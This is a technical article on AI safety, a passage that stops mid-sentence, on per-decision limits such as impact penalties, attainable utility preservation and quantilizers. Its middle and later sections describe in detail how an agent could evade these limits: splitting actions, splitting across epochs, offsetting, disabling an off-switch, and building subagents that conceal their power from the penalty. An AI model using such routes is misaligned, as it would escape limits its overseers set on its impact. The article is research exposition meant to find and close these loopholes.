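# How agents can get around limits on single decisions by splitting actions or building subagents

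## Why limits are set on single decisions, and two ways around them

A per-decision limit is a cap, a penalty or a sampling rule that applies separately to each action of an artificial agent. AI safety researchers have discussed such limits since the early 2010s as a way to get useful work from a system without first listing everything it must leave alone. But an agent can still cause harm without breaking the limit. It can reach a large effect through many steps that each satisfy the limit (action splitting), or it can build or start another agent or process (a subagent) whose behaviour the limit may not count as the agent's own. Researchers disagree about how serious each route is and what the limit should apply to instead.

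### Why hold an optimizer back

An optimizer scores options and picks the highest-scoring one it finds. The scores depend on a model of the world and an objective, and both contain mistakes. An option can therefore score highest because it is good or because its score is too high, and a longer search is more likely to find overrated options.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in robot-style planning tasks. They paired a published world model, a network that predicts where a series of actions will lead, with a standard planner. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples again around those, and repeats. On a task that required steering through a door between two rooms, the plan after 11 rounds of search solved 56% of 148 problems. After 30 rounds it solved 39%, and after 60 rounds 28%, although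 the predicted distance to the goal had kept shrinking through round 30. The effect was small or absent in six of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner they tried, where the final plan failed at most 8% of the problems that some earlier round had solved.

World models can make crude mistakes. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a world model that predicted a cube would stick to a robot's arm even when the grasp missed it. Better search can't fix this error, but retraining the model on the failures helped.

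There is also a general reason to expect trouble. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two world models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders, so that a switch one model rates as an improvement makes things worse under the other. If the agent can use any policy, including ones that change over time, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them rates all policies equally. The result shows that such a pair exists, but it doesn't show how much the agent would lose or whether its search would ever find the pair.

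Objectives fail in the same way. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit a single boost and never finished the race. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the mechanism easy to see. A text generator has three possible outputs, with these numbers:

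| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is a decent guide to the two common outputs. But a maximizer always picks C and gets an acceptability of 0.4, while the generator alone would average about 0.74. This is usually called overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

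A proxy can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy brings about catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also proves that, under mild conditions, some proxy exists with which a sufficiently constrained agent does better than the present level. The case for limits rests equally on both results, because designers want some optimization but not the maximum.

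### Agents, policies and values

The arguments about limits use terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each time step t, the agent observes the world's state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, and receives a numerical reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

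The value V of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The value Q of an action in a state is the same total if the agent takes that action first and acts as well as possible afterwards. With E for the expected value and s₀ = s:

V(s) = max over π of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(next state) ]

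V(s) is then simply the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions.

V can be computed for any reward function, not only the agent's actual one, r. For a different reward function, V is the score the agent could expect if it dropped its task and pursued that goal optimally from now on. This is the agent's attainable utility for that goal. An agent with high attainable utility for many different goals is powerful, in a fairly ordinary sense of the word.

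### Two families of limit

An impact penalty leaves the search alone and changes the score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at every step the reward

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

where b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent that must cross a room loses little by walking around a vase, so a modest penalty protects the vase, while an agent that must make an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the charge. The deviation d can count the states that have become harder to reach. Or it can track changes in the agent's attainable utility for a set of goals, which is the idea of attainable utility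 preservation (AUP), the measure that Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proposed. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, call both kinds indexical, because they depend on what this particular agent could do and not only on what is true of the world.

Sampling from trusted behaviour limits the search itself. The best-known rule of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The designer supplies a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, and the agent ranks them by expected score and draws at random from the best fraction q. At q = 1 the agent merely imitates, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches picking the best action the demonstrators might have taken. Carey therefore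 describes the method as lying between imitation and optimization. For the three outputs above with q = ½, the best half by proxy score consists of all of C and nearly all of A, so the agent produces A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time. The average acceptability is 0.88, better than the untouched generator and far better than the maximizer. Output C is twice as likely as before, and the method guarantees that at this q no output becomes more than twice as likely in a single draw.

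### Doing nothing as a yardstick

An impact penalty measures change against a baseline. The agent's starting state is a poor baseline when the world changes by itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a hungry customer. An agent penalized for differences from the starting state takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. Most proposals therefore compare the world with what would have happened without the agent. To do this, they use a no-op, written ∅, an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

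Two baselines follow from it. The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done ∅ from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had replaced only its latest action with ∅.

A second conveyor belt example shows how the inaction and stepwise baselines differ. The belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase breaks because nobody would have saved it. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent does best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and simple learning agents in their experiments did it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive.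 Once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid.

But the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so the comparison shows no breakage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also contains a vase on the belt that breaks, so the agent is never penalized for the damage. An inaction rollout, which simulates a stretch of doing nothing after the action, fixes this. The agent's model runs forward under ∅ once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two runs. The vase breaks only in the first run, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

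Even so, ∅ is not always a sensible baseline. At any moment on a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. Because the penalty is measured against that crash, it does not increase if the agent spills coffee in the car.

### Twenty half-steps and a pump

If a 10-centimetre rise in a tank's water level would flood the room, a rule might forbid any single action from changing the level by more than 1 centimetre. An agent could still flood the room by raising the level 0.5 centimetres twenty times, because the rule applies to each action separately. Checking each step against the stepwise inaction baseline would not help, since each comparison starts from the level that the earlier steps have already reached. The inaction baseline would register the full 10 centimetres, but it would also bring back the incentive to offset.

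Tian and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to fix their planners by keeping every action within the range of the training data. On the two-room task, the share of problems that the search solved and then lost fell from 52% to 37%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it stayed at 16%, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. As in action splitting, the limit applied to single actions while the planner optimized over sequences, but here the planner was not using small steps to build up a large effect.

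Now suppose the agent builds something. It spends three steps connecting a pump to the tank, which doesn't change the water level, and a fourth switching the pump on, which raises the level by 0.5 centimetres. The agent does ∅ from then on, but the pump keeps adding 0.5 centimetres per step, and the room floods nineteen steps later. A check against the stepwise inaction baseline detects no problem during those nineteen steps, because the agent's latest action was ∅ and the actual and baseline states are therefore identical.

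An inaction rollout would catch this pump, because the run in which the agent flicks the switch ends in a flood and the run without it does not. The fourth step therefore receives the whole penalty. This works because the penalty depends on the water. If it depends instead on what the agent can do, as in AUP, it is much less clear that the rollout would catch the pump, since a machine the agent cannot command need not change the agent's abilities at all. A machine that can also observe the agent and adjust to it is an even harder case.

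### Where the worry came from

Before the formulas existed, people already suspected that a restrained agent might produce an unrestrained one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent that is content once its expected score reaches a set level, and argued that it could easily reach that level by turning itself into a maximizer. Commenters added that it could also build one. In September 2015 Armstrong wrote a post about the problem, *The subagent problem is really hard*. Two months later MIRI raised the same objection when it presented quantilizers, and replied that a quantilizer will tend not to delegate to a maximizer if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution.

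The debate became technical in 2018, when Krakovna and colleagues, and Turner, published impact measures precise enough for others to look for loopholes in them. Armstrong found a loophole in the measures that penalize gains in the agent's own power, and described it in a series of posts in early 2020. One of these, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, explains how a powerful subagent can keep the first agent's expected rewards steady, which keeps the penalty very low. Naiff and Goel regard the subagent as one case of a more general problem, since an agent could also persuade a human to do the work.

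Turner holds that summing penalties over the actions of a plan already deals with splitting, because many small penalties add up to at least as much as one large one. Armstrong objects that an agent can use a subagent to get around a penalty on its own power, because the penalty does not measure what the subagent can do. Others would limit the whole policy, arguing that a risk that is tolerable in one decision compounds over many. And some hold that a limit must extend to whatever the agent builds, or the agent can satisfy it by handing the task to something that has no limit.

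## The case that summed penalties leave nothing to gain from splitting

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argues that summed penalties already deal with splitting, because the penalties for a plan's actions can't total less than the difference between carrying out the plan and doing nothing. The argument holds for Turner's 2018 formula but is weaker for the simpler 2019 formula. Both its strength and its side effects depend on how the designer divides time.

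### What the agent pays for

Turner defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Spending resources on one goal makes an agent less able to achieve others, while gathering resources makes it more able to achieve nearly all goals. Both count as impact, so the penalty uses absolute differences.

The agent's own goal, u_A, scores outcomes between 0 and 1. The penalty covers every computable goal u, scored on the same scale. Attainable utility, written Q_u, is calculated here over a fixed number of future steps without discounting, and it is 0 for every goal once the agent is shut down.

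Take a plan of n actions. For the k-th action, the agent's model runs two branches to the end of the plan. In the inaction branch the agent carries out the first k − 1 actions and then does ∅. In the action branch it carries out the first k actions and then does ∅. The penalty is

Penalty(aₖ) = Σ over u of 2^(−ℓ(u)) · | E[Q_u after the inaction branch] − E[Q_u after the action branch] |

where ℓ(u) is the length of a program that computes u, so that simple goals weigh more than complicated ones. Turner's illustration is a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down:

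| Action | Inaction branch | Action branch |
|---|---|---|
| Open | ∅, ∅, ∅ | open, ∅, ∅ |
| Walk | open, ∅, ∅ | open, walk, ∅ |
| Sit | open, walk, ∅ | open, walk, sit |

Some effects, such as a temporary self-improvement, fade before the plan ends. Turner therefore suggests making a second comparison right after the action and applying the larger of the two penalties.

These numbers need a scale. Turner imagines a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal, and calls the penalty for sending that signal ImpactUnit. The designer then picks a number N and gives the agent the utility

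u′(plan) = u_A(plan) − Σₖ Penalty(aₖ) / (N · ImpactUnit)

Since u_A never exceeds 1 and doing nothing scores at least 0, a plan whose penalties add up to more than N · ImpactUnit always scores lower than doing nothing. N therefore limits the plan's total impact, measured in paperclips' worth, and Turner would start it small and raise it until the agent becomes useful. An agent might try to inflate the unit, so any action it expects to have that effect gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than u_A can offset. The agent also keeps using the smallest nonzero unit it has measured so far.

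One gap remains, because u′ only grades future plans and the agent makes a new plan at every step. Suppose that pressing a button costs a scaled penalty of 0.1 and promises a gain of 0.5. No single plan would include more than five presses. But if the presses keep failing, the agent plans afresh after each failure, with nothing on its account, and can go on pressing indefinitely. This is action splitting by way of replanning: every plan stays within the budget and the series of plans does not. Turner's fix is a term called PastImpacts, the sum of the scaled penalties the agent has already incurred:

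u″ = u_A if all remaining actions are ∅, and u′ − PastImpacts otherwise

After five failed presses, PastImpacts is 0.5. A sixth press would be worth 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1, while stopping is worth 0, so the agent stops. Turner also proves that, if ImpactUnit stays constant, the agent expects to give a plan the same score halfway through as it did at the start.

### A bucket of paint and a closet

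A small example shows the formula at work. An agent stands next to a bucket of paint, with a closet behind a one-way door. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the neighbouring square, or enter the closet, from which it can't return. Its own goal is a painted square. The penalty covers just four goals, each with weight ¼, and the designer sets N = 1 and ImpactUnit = 0.5. The upper rows give the attainable utility for each goal:

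| | After ∅ | After painting | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Penalty ÷ (N · ImpactUnit) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Final utility | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

Painting rules out one of the four goals and earns the agent its reward, for a net utility of ½. Entering the closet rules out two and earns nothing, for a net utility of −1. So the agent paints the square and then does nothing.

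If the agent painted the square and then entered the closet, the second action would be compared with painting and then standing still. The only further loss is the chance to be outside the closet, which adds a penalty of ¼ and brings the total to ½. Comparing the final situation directly with doing nothing also gives ½, since two of the four goals have gone from 1 to 0.

### Why the steps add up

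The match between those two totals follows from how the branches line up. In the table of the door, the walk and the chair, the action branch in each row is the inaction branch in the next. Write Vₖ for the attainable utility of some goal at the end of the plan if the agent carries out the first k actions and then does nothing. V₀ belongs to doing nothing throughout and Vₙ to the whole plan. For that goal, the k-th action costs |Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁|, and the triangle inequality gives

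|V₁ − V₀| + |V₂ − V₁| + … + |Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁| ≥ |Vₙ − V₀|

The inequality still holds when the penalties for each goal are weighted and added up, so the agent's total penalty is at least what it would have been for the whole plan as a single action. The two are equal when each goal's attainable utility only rises or only falls, as in the painted room. When a goal's attainable utility moves back and forth, the total is larger because it includes changes that later cancel out.

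Splitting a step into smaller ones can't lower the total, because adding a stop between two points replaces one distance with two that together are at least as long. ImpactUnit is still the penalty for a single signal to the paperclip device, so the scaled total can't fall either. For the same reason, the agent can't reduce its total penalty by undoing what it has done, which removes the incentive to offset that the inaction baseline creates.

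This argument shows only that splitting a plan doesn't lower the total penalty. If a plan remakes the world but leaves V₀ and Vₙ close together for every goal with non-negligible weight, the inequality holds and the penalty is small. According to a theorem of Turner's, if an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other computable goal. A reader replying to Turner (username TurnTrout) on LessWrong objected that the proof relies on an undefined notion of a high-scoring observation, and sketched a direct way to construct the second goal. The theorem therefore seems sound, but it guarantees only some penalty, which could be tiny because the second goal may be so complicated that its weight is negligible.

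### Caps, squares and free allowances

The result depends on the shape of the penalty. Take the 10-centimetre rise in the water tank again, and compare three rules:

| Number of steps | Rise per step | Cap of 1 cm per action | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | forbidden | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 cm | forbidden | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 cm | allowed | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 cm | allowed | 10 | 1 |

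An agent can get around a cap on each step by splitting a change into enough small steps. A squared penalty also encourages splitting because it forgives small changes and punishes large ones, the same property that makes it look like a sensible compromise. If the agent reaches a change of size D in n equal steps, the total penalty is n · (D/n)² = D²/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

If the penalty for each step is its size raised to the power p, a change of size D made in n equal steps has a total penalty of Dᵖ · n^(1−p). Splitting lowers this total when p is greater than 1 and raises it when p is less than 1. It makes no difference only when p = 1, as with Turner's absolute differences. Even then, a tolerance for noise can give the agent a reason to split. If the rule ignores any rise below 0.2 centimetres, the hundred small steps in the table incur no penalty.

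Squaring the total change from a fixed starting point would also stop the agent from gaining by splitting, but it would bring back the incentive to offset.

### The one-step version

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave AUP a form that an agent can learn by trial and error. They replaced the set of all computable goals with a small set of auxiliary reward functions, which can even be random, and the comparison over a whole plan with a comparison over one step:

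Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the agent's task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(s) is either the penalty for some mild action or the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Each branch now stops after one step instead of running to a common end point, and Qᵢ is calculated as if the agent pursues goal i as well as it can from there. Whether the differences still connect from one step to the next depends on the world. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, and nothing changes while the agent does ∅, then each difference equals γ · |Vᵢ(new state) − Vᵢ(old state)|. The differences then connect as before, apart from the factor γ, so splitting gains nothing before scaling.

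The chain breaks if the world changes even when the agent does nothing. The action branch of one step ends at the new state, but the inaction branch of the next step ends wherever that state has drifted after a step of ∅. No penalty covers this drift, even if the agent caused it. Suppose one auxiliary goal is a dry floor, and the agent switches on the pump. The penalty is close to zero, because an agent that wanted a dry floor could switch the pump off one step later. The room then floods during steps of ∅, which incur no penalty.

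Turner and colleagues describe the same failure with an off-switch. Their agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two time steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Comparing with shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default discount factor of 0.996. The one-step penalty is 1, since an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step.

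Their remedy is an inaction rollout. In their experiments, the planning agents followed each action with ∅ until the ninth time step and compared the branches there. Because the end point is shared, each difference again starts where the previous one ended, as in 2018. The end point of a fixed-length rollout moves forward with the agent, so the match is only approximate unless everything has settled by the time the rollout ends. The model-free version had no rollouts, and it disabled its off-switch at the usual penalty strengths.

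An agent could also exploit the one-step comparison on purpose. Another reader replying to TurnTrout imagined an agent that needs 100 steps to seize control and first builds a device that can set it back by one step. The device removes the difference between taking the next step of the plan and doing nothing, so no single step counts as progress.

Splitting can also lower the total penalty if the agent divides each penalty by its current ability (using that as Scale), because the divisor grows as its ability does. Doubling its attainable utility in one step gives a penalty of 1, before multiplying by λ. Doubling it in ten equal steps gives 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19, or about 0.72, and the total approaches ln 2, about 0.69, as the steps get smaller. For a tenfold gain, the penalty is 9 in one step and about 2.3 in many small ones. Splitting lowers the total even in a static world where the undivided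 penalties add up correctly. The 2018 version doesn't have this problem, because the agent always divides by the smallest ImpactUnit it has measured, so the divisor never grows.

### A budget that renews

The 2018 version has its own weakness. Turner adds up impact over a long period called an epoch, for example 100 years, and resets PastImpacts to zero when a new one begins. The agent can therefore have up to N units of impact in each epoch, or 10N over ten epochs. This leaves the same loophole as a per-decision limit, because the agent can split a large change across epochs instead of actions. If N is 10, the agent can't make a change of 1,000 units in one epoch, but it can do so by working steadily in the same direction for a hundred epochs.

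This matters more when the epoch is shorter. With an epoch of 100 years it's a remote worry, but with an epoch of one day the agent gets 365 budgets a year. The agent ignores everything that happens after the current epoch, so it has no reason to plan across the boundary. But if it has the same goal every day, it can push the world in the same direction every day without planning ahead.

Turner considered removing the boundary but found no clean way to do it. As the horizon becomes infinite, the long-term impact of making one paperclip probably shrinks to zero, which leaves no unit of measurement. A window that always covers the next 100 years would make the agent score the same plan differently at different times. The boundary also means that the comparison captures less and less long-term impact as the epoch runs out, so an agent might wait until late to act, or arrange for the effects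 to arrive after the end. Turner calls the second tactic impact shunting and hoped that a separate test, intent verification, would catch it.

### When small steps cost too much

Adding up the penalties for every step guards against splitting, but it also heavily penalizes some harmless plans. Suppose a robot needs two pushes to move a trolley across a railway line. The first push leaves the trolley on the rails, where a train would hit it if the robot then did nothing. Suppose also that this wreck would change the weighted attainable utilities by 0.4. The first push gets a penalty of 0.4 because it leads to a wreck in the action branch, and the second gets another 0.4 because it prevents the wreck that happens in the inaction branch. The total penalty is 0.8 for a plan that leaves the world almost unchanged, so with the budget of 0.5 from the painted room example, the robot would never start.

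*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists this among its open questions and credits a reader called cousin_it with pointing out that some low-impact plans begin with high-impact steps, so the agent has to carry them out in awkward ways. In one of Turner's test worlds, the agent waited until near the end of its plan before stepping into a dog's path. This problem is hard to remove without losing something designers want. Turner wanted the penalty to cover plans that are dangerous to interrupt, and if somebody switches the robot off after the first push, the trolley stays on the rails.

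The robot could avoid the extra penalty by using one action to start a machine that pushes the trolley all the way across. In the inaction branch the trolley never moves, and in the action branch it ends up safely on the other side, so the long-term penalty falls from 0.8 to nearly nothing. The comparison right after the action may restore part of the penalty if having the machine makes the robot more capable. Summing penalties removes the agent's reason to split its work, but any penalty that rises with the number of steps rewards the agent for doing more in each step. This gives the agent a reason to delegate, because few single actions can do as much as starting another agent.

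A penalty that doesn't depend on step size would remove that pressure, at least for the agent's own actions. In 2018 Turner left open whether AUP needed this property. The obvious method is to compare the whole plan with doing nothing and ignore the steps in between, but this makes the agent inconsistent over time. Halfway across the rails, the robot would compare its remaining plan with standing still, so the second push, meant to cancel the first, would count as an impact. In a later comment, TurnTrout tentatively reported a new version of the long-term penalty that seems to converge to the same value however the actions are divided, and that removes the problem that finer steps "could arbitrarily drive up the penalty". A rule for dividing the agent's actions still doesn't settle how to count a machine's steps, because those aren't the agent's actions.

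### Does a successor count?

Turner thought that the 2018 formula already covered this case. *Towards a New Impact Measure* states that creating a high-impact successor is basically as impactful as being that successor, because AUP's penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame for a change. When the agent switches on a successor, the successor runs until the end of the plan in the action branch but doesn't run in the inaction branch. Everything the agent expects the successor to do in that time affects a single penalty, which could use up the agent's whole budget at once.

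But the formula counts the successor's actions only insofar as they change what the first agent could attain afterwards. The claim therefore also assumes that a machine powerful enough to transform the world will noticeably change its maker's abilities. That is plausible if the successor takes orders from its maker or uses up resources its maker would need, but less obvious if it takes care to leave those abilities unchanged. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says the dissertation offers no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* tests the assumption about the maker's abilities in a small gridworld, where a robot can assemble a subagent from three pieces lying next to it.

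## The case that a subagent defeats penalties on the agent's own power

A subagent that its maker can't command may be able to do a great deal while the maker's own attainable utility stays the same. Armstrong's 2020 series of posts, *Subagents and impact measures*, works out how this affects impact penalties. The penalties often still impose some restraint, and how much depends on the baseline and on whether the penalty covers gains in ability, losses, or both.

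### Two buttons and three loose parts

The main example, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, is a small grid world. Each turn, the agent can move one square horizontally or vertically, handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing (∅). Three pieces lie just to its west, and it can assemble them into a second robot with the same abilities.

The agent's goal is a blue button in the east, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps onto it. A short corridor leads there in 9 turns and a winding one in 28. A one-way door just before the button lets robots go east but not back.

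The penalty uses an auxiliary reward function R, which pays 1 the first time any robot steps onto the red button beside the short corridor. The agent doesn't collect this reward, and the designer uses it only to measure ability. V_R is the agent's attainable utility for R. When the button is d moves away and no other robot is involved, V_R = γᵈ. At the start d is 8, so V_R = γ⁸. Armstrong leaves γ open, but the numbers here use γ = 0.9, which makes the starting value 0.43. The agent maximizes its reward for the blue button minus ω · D, where D measures how far V_R has moved from its baseline value and ω is the penalty's weight. This is AUP with a single auxiliary goal.

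The red button stands for an ability that designers would rather the agent did not have. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that spends too long near the button has a small chance of letting the AI out into the real world.

### Doing nothing while the subagent works

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the actual and baseline states are identical whenever the agent's latest action was ∅, at least in a deterministic world, so any measure of the distance between them is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent can therefore do ∅ forever without penalty, whatever the subagent does. The agent can be penalized only for the steps leading up to the subagent's creation.

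Those steps can also avoid a penalty. The agent first builds the subagent's body, without legs, on the square to its south. A robot without legs can't fetch anything, so the agent's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, and V_R is the same as if it had done ∅. V_R still doesn't change when the agent next installs a program that makes the subagent do nothing for the first two turns and then whatever the agent wants.

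Attaching the legs risks raising V_R, because a mobile subagent might reach the red button before the agent could. The two turns of waiting prevent this. Armstrong checks a tight case, in which the button is diagonally south-west of the agent and right next to the subagent. The agent could reach the button in two turns. The subagent could reach it in one, but only after the agent spent at least one turn finishing the subagent, so using it saves no time even without the wait. The penalty therefore stays at zero throughout, and two turns later the subagent is free to go anywhere.

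This works because V_R describes something the agent never does. It is the score the agent would get if it pursued R, and the subagent can respond to whether that is happening. In *In theory*, another post in the series, Armstrong extends the idea to AUP's one-step formula with any number of auxiliary goals. Suppose the agent can build the subagent in a single action, and the subagent can see which policy its maker is following. The agent gives it this program for the next turn:

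- If the agent starts to maximize one of the auxiliary goals, take yourself apart.
- Otherwise, pursue the agent's real goal.

The penalty for building the subagent compares Q_R(s, build) with Q_R(s, ∅) for each auxiliary goal R, and Q_R(s, build) is calculated as if the agent will maximize R from the next turn on. If the agent did that, the subagent would dismantle itself and the world would return to what it would have been had the agent done nothing, so the two Q-values match for every auxiliary goal, however many there are. But the agent doesn't actually maximize R, so the subagent stays.

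Self-destruction isn't essential, because the subagent only has to keep the agent's expected value for each auxiliary goal the same as it would be without a subagent. Suppose the agent could expect 0.43 for some auxiliary goal without a subagent, 0.60 with the subagent's full help, and 0 if the subagent obstructed it as much as possible. A subagent that would help with probability 0.72 and obstruct otherwise keeps the expected value at about 0.43. The subagent can use a different probability for each auxiliary goal, since it sees which one the agent is pursuing.

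Commenters on *In theory* traced the loophole to the form of the penalty, which applies to the difference one action makes and not to large changes as such. This is the same weakness that other per-decision limits have. A large increase in what the subagent can do incurs no penalty if it happens during turns when the agent does ∅.

The gain in power is clearer in another of Armstrong's worlds. A long corridor has teleporters in alcoves along one side, and a robot that touches one can teleport anywhere from then on. Nobody can reach the red button without teleporting, so V_R measures how close the agent is to acquiring this ability. Under a heavy penalty, the agent zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves away from the nearest teleporter, as its designers wanted. But if it has the parts, it builds a subagent beside it and then does nothing. The subagent walks into a teleporter and teleports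 to the blue button. The agent gains from this if its own walk would have taken at least about three turns longer than building the subagent.

A reader of the illustrated post argued that the one-step formula also lets an agent bring about an auxiliary goal without a penalty, by building a subagent slightly worse at that goal than the agent is and letting it act. The agent's own best effort still determines Q, so Q doesn't change when the subagent achieves the goal.

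### Rollouts the subagent can recognize

Part of this problem comes from delay. Krakovna pointed out in reply that a stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts misses delayed effects of every kind. Armstrong therefore considers rollouts too, but lets the agent follow any fixed policy π₀, not only ∅, in both simulated copies of the world. The penalty compares V_R between the two copies during the rollouts.

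Suppose π₀ has the agent pace back and forth. The agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's ability to maximize R as long as the agent follows π₀, and otherwise to do as it likes. This restriction lapses as soon as the agent departs from π₀. V_R is calculated in both copies of the world on the assumption that the agent paces, so it is the same in both, and building the subagent incurs no penalty. The real agent then stands still, which frees the subagent. The agent still incurs no penalty, because its latest action is always ∅.

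The trick fails when π₀ is inaction, because the real agent and the imagined one then behave identically and the subagent can't tell which world it is in. Signaling to the subagent with a harmless movement, such as spinning on the spot, doesn't avoid the penalty, as a reader with the username Gurkenglas pointed out. When the agent spins, the penalty compares a future in which it spun and then waited with one in which it only waited. The subagent runs all over the grid in the first and restrains itself in the second, so the agent is penalized for spinning. Armstrong corrected the post.

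A designer should therefore use the same policy for the baseline step and for the rollout. If both use ∅, the penalty for building the subagent includes whatever the subagent will do to V_R while the agent does nothing, and the agent intends to do nothing from then on. Armstrong treats this arrangement as an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. Turner's 2018 formula also runs both branches under ∅, but only to the end of the plan.

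### A penalty on gaining power

Under the inaction baseline the agent can't reset the comparison by standing still. If the agent had never acted, nothing in this world would have changed, so the baseline value of V_R is always γ⁸. Consider first a penalty that covers only gains:

D = max(0, V_R − γ⁸)

The agent pays nothing as long as it stays at least eight moves from the red button. The short corridor passes right beside the button, where V_R would be γ, or 0.9, so an agent under a heavy penalty takes the winding corridor. If it can build a subagent in, say, five turns, it has a better option:

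| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Reward | Largest gain in V_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Agent takes the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Agent builds a subagent, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

The third plan beats the second whenever building the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns. When the subagent passes the red button, it could press the button in one move. But V_R measures what the agent itself could do, and the agent is still at the start, eight moves from the button.

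Escaping the penalty this way requires the agent to give up some control. If the subagent obeyed shouted orders, the agent could best maximize R by shouting "go south" as the subagent passed the button. V_R would jump to about 0.9, and the penalty would be the same as if the agent had walked there itself. An obedient subagent would therefore have to take the winding corridor to avoid the penalty. When the agent has full control, the subagent's actions are in effect its own and the penalty covers them, so the agent escapes the penalty only to the extent that it can't call the subagent back.

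The agent must also avoid having control over the subagent while building it. It should install the program as early as possible and make it hard to change, since it could use a nearly finished robot that it can still reprogram to press the red button. The program tells the subagent to do nothing until it sees that the agent isn't pursuing R, and then to do as it pleases within certain restrictions.

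Those restrictions are what remains of the penalty. If the red button is in the short corridor, any robot taking that route has to step on it. The subagent then can't take the route without incurring a penalty, because as it approaches the button, the agent's best way to get R is to wait for the subagent to arrive, and V_R climbs from γ⁷ to 1. If the penalty is heavy, the subagent has to go the long way round.

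But the remaining restriction is weaker than the original one. Armstrong shows this by changing the auxiliary reward so that it is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can walk down the short corridor, stay on the button for two turns, and move on without triggering the reward. The agent can't do the same, because V_R is calculated as if it would choose an odd number. The designer wanted to prevent the agent from becoming able to do X, but the subagent is only prevented from doing X.

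Armstrong compares the weaker rule to an older proposal, twenty billion questions, from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. It describes the world by a huge list of facts and penalizes the AI for changing them. Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples, and formalize the penalty as the expected size of the largest deviation on the list:

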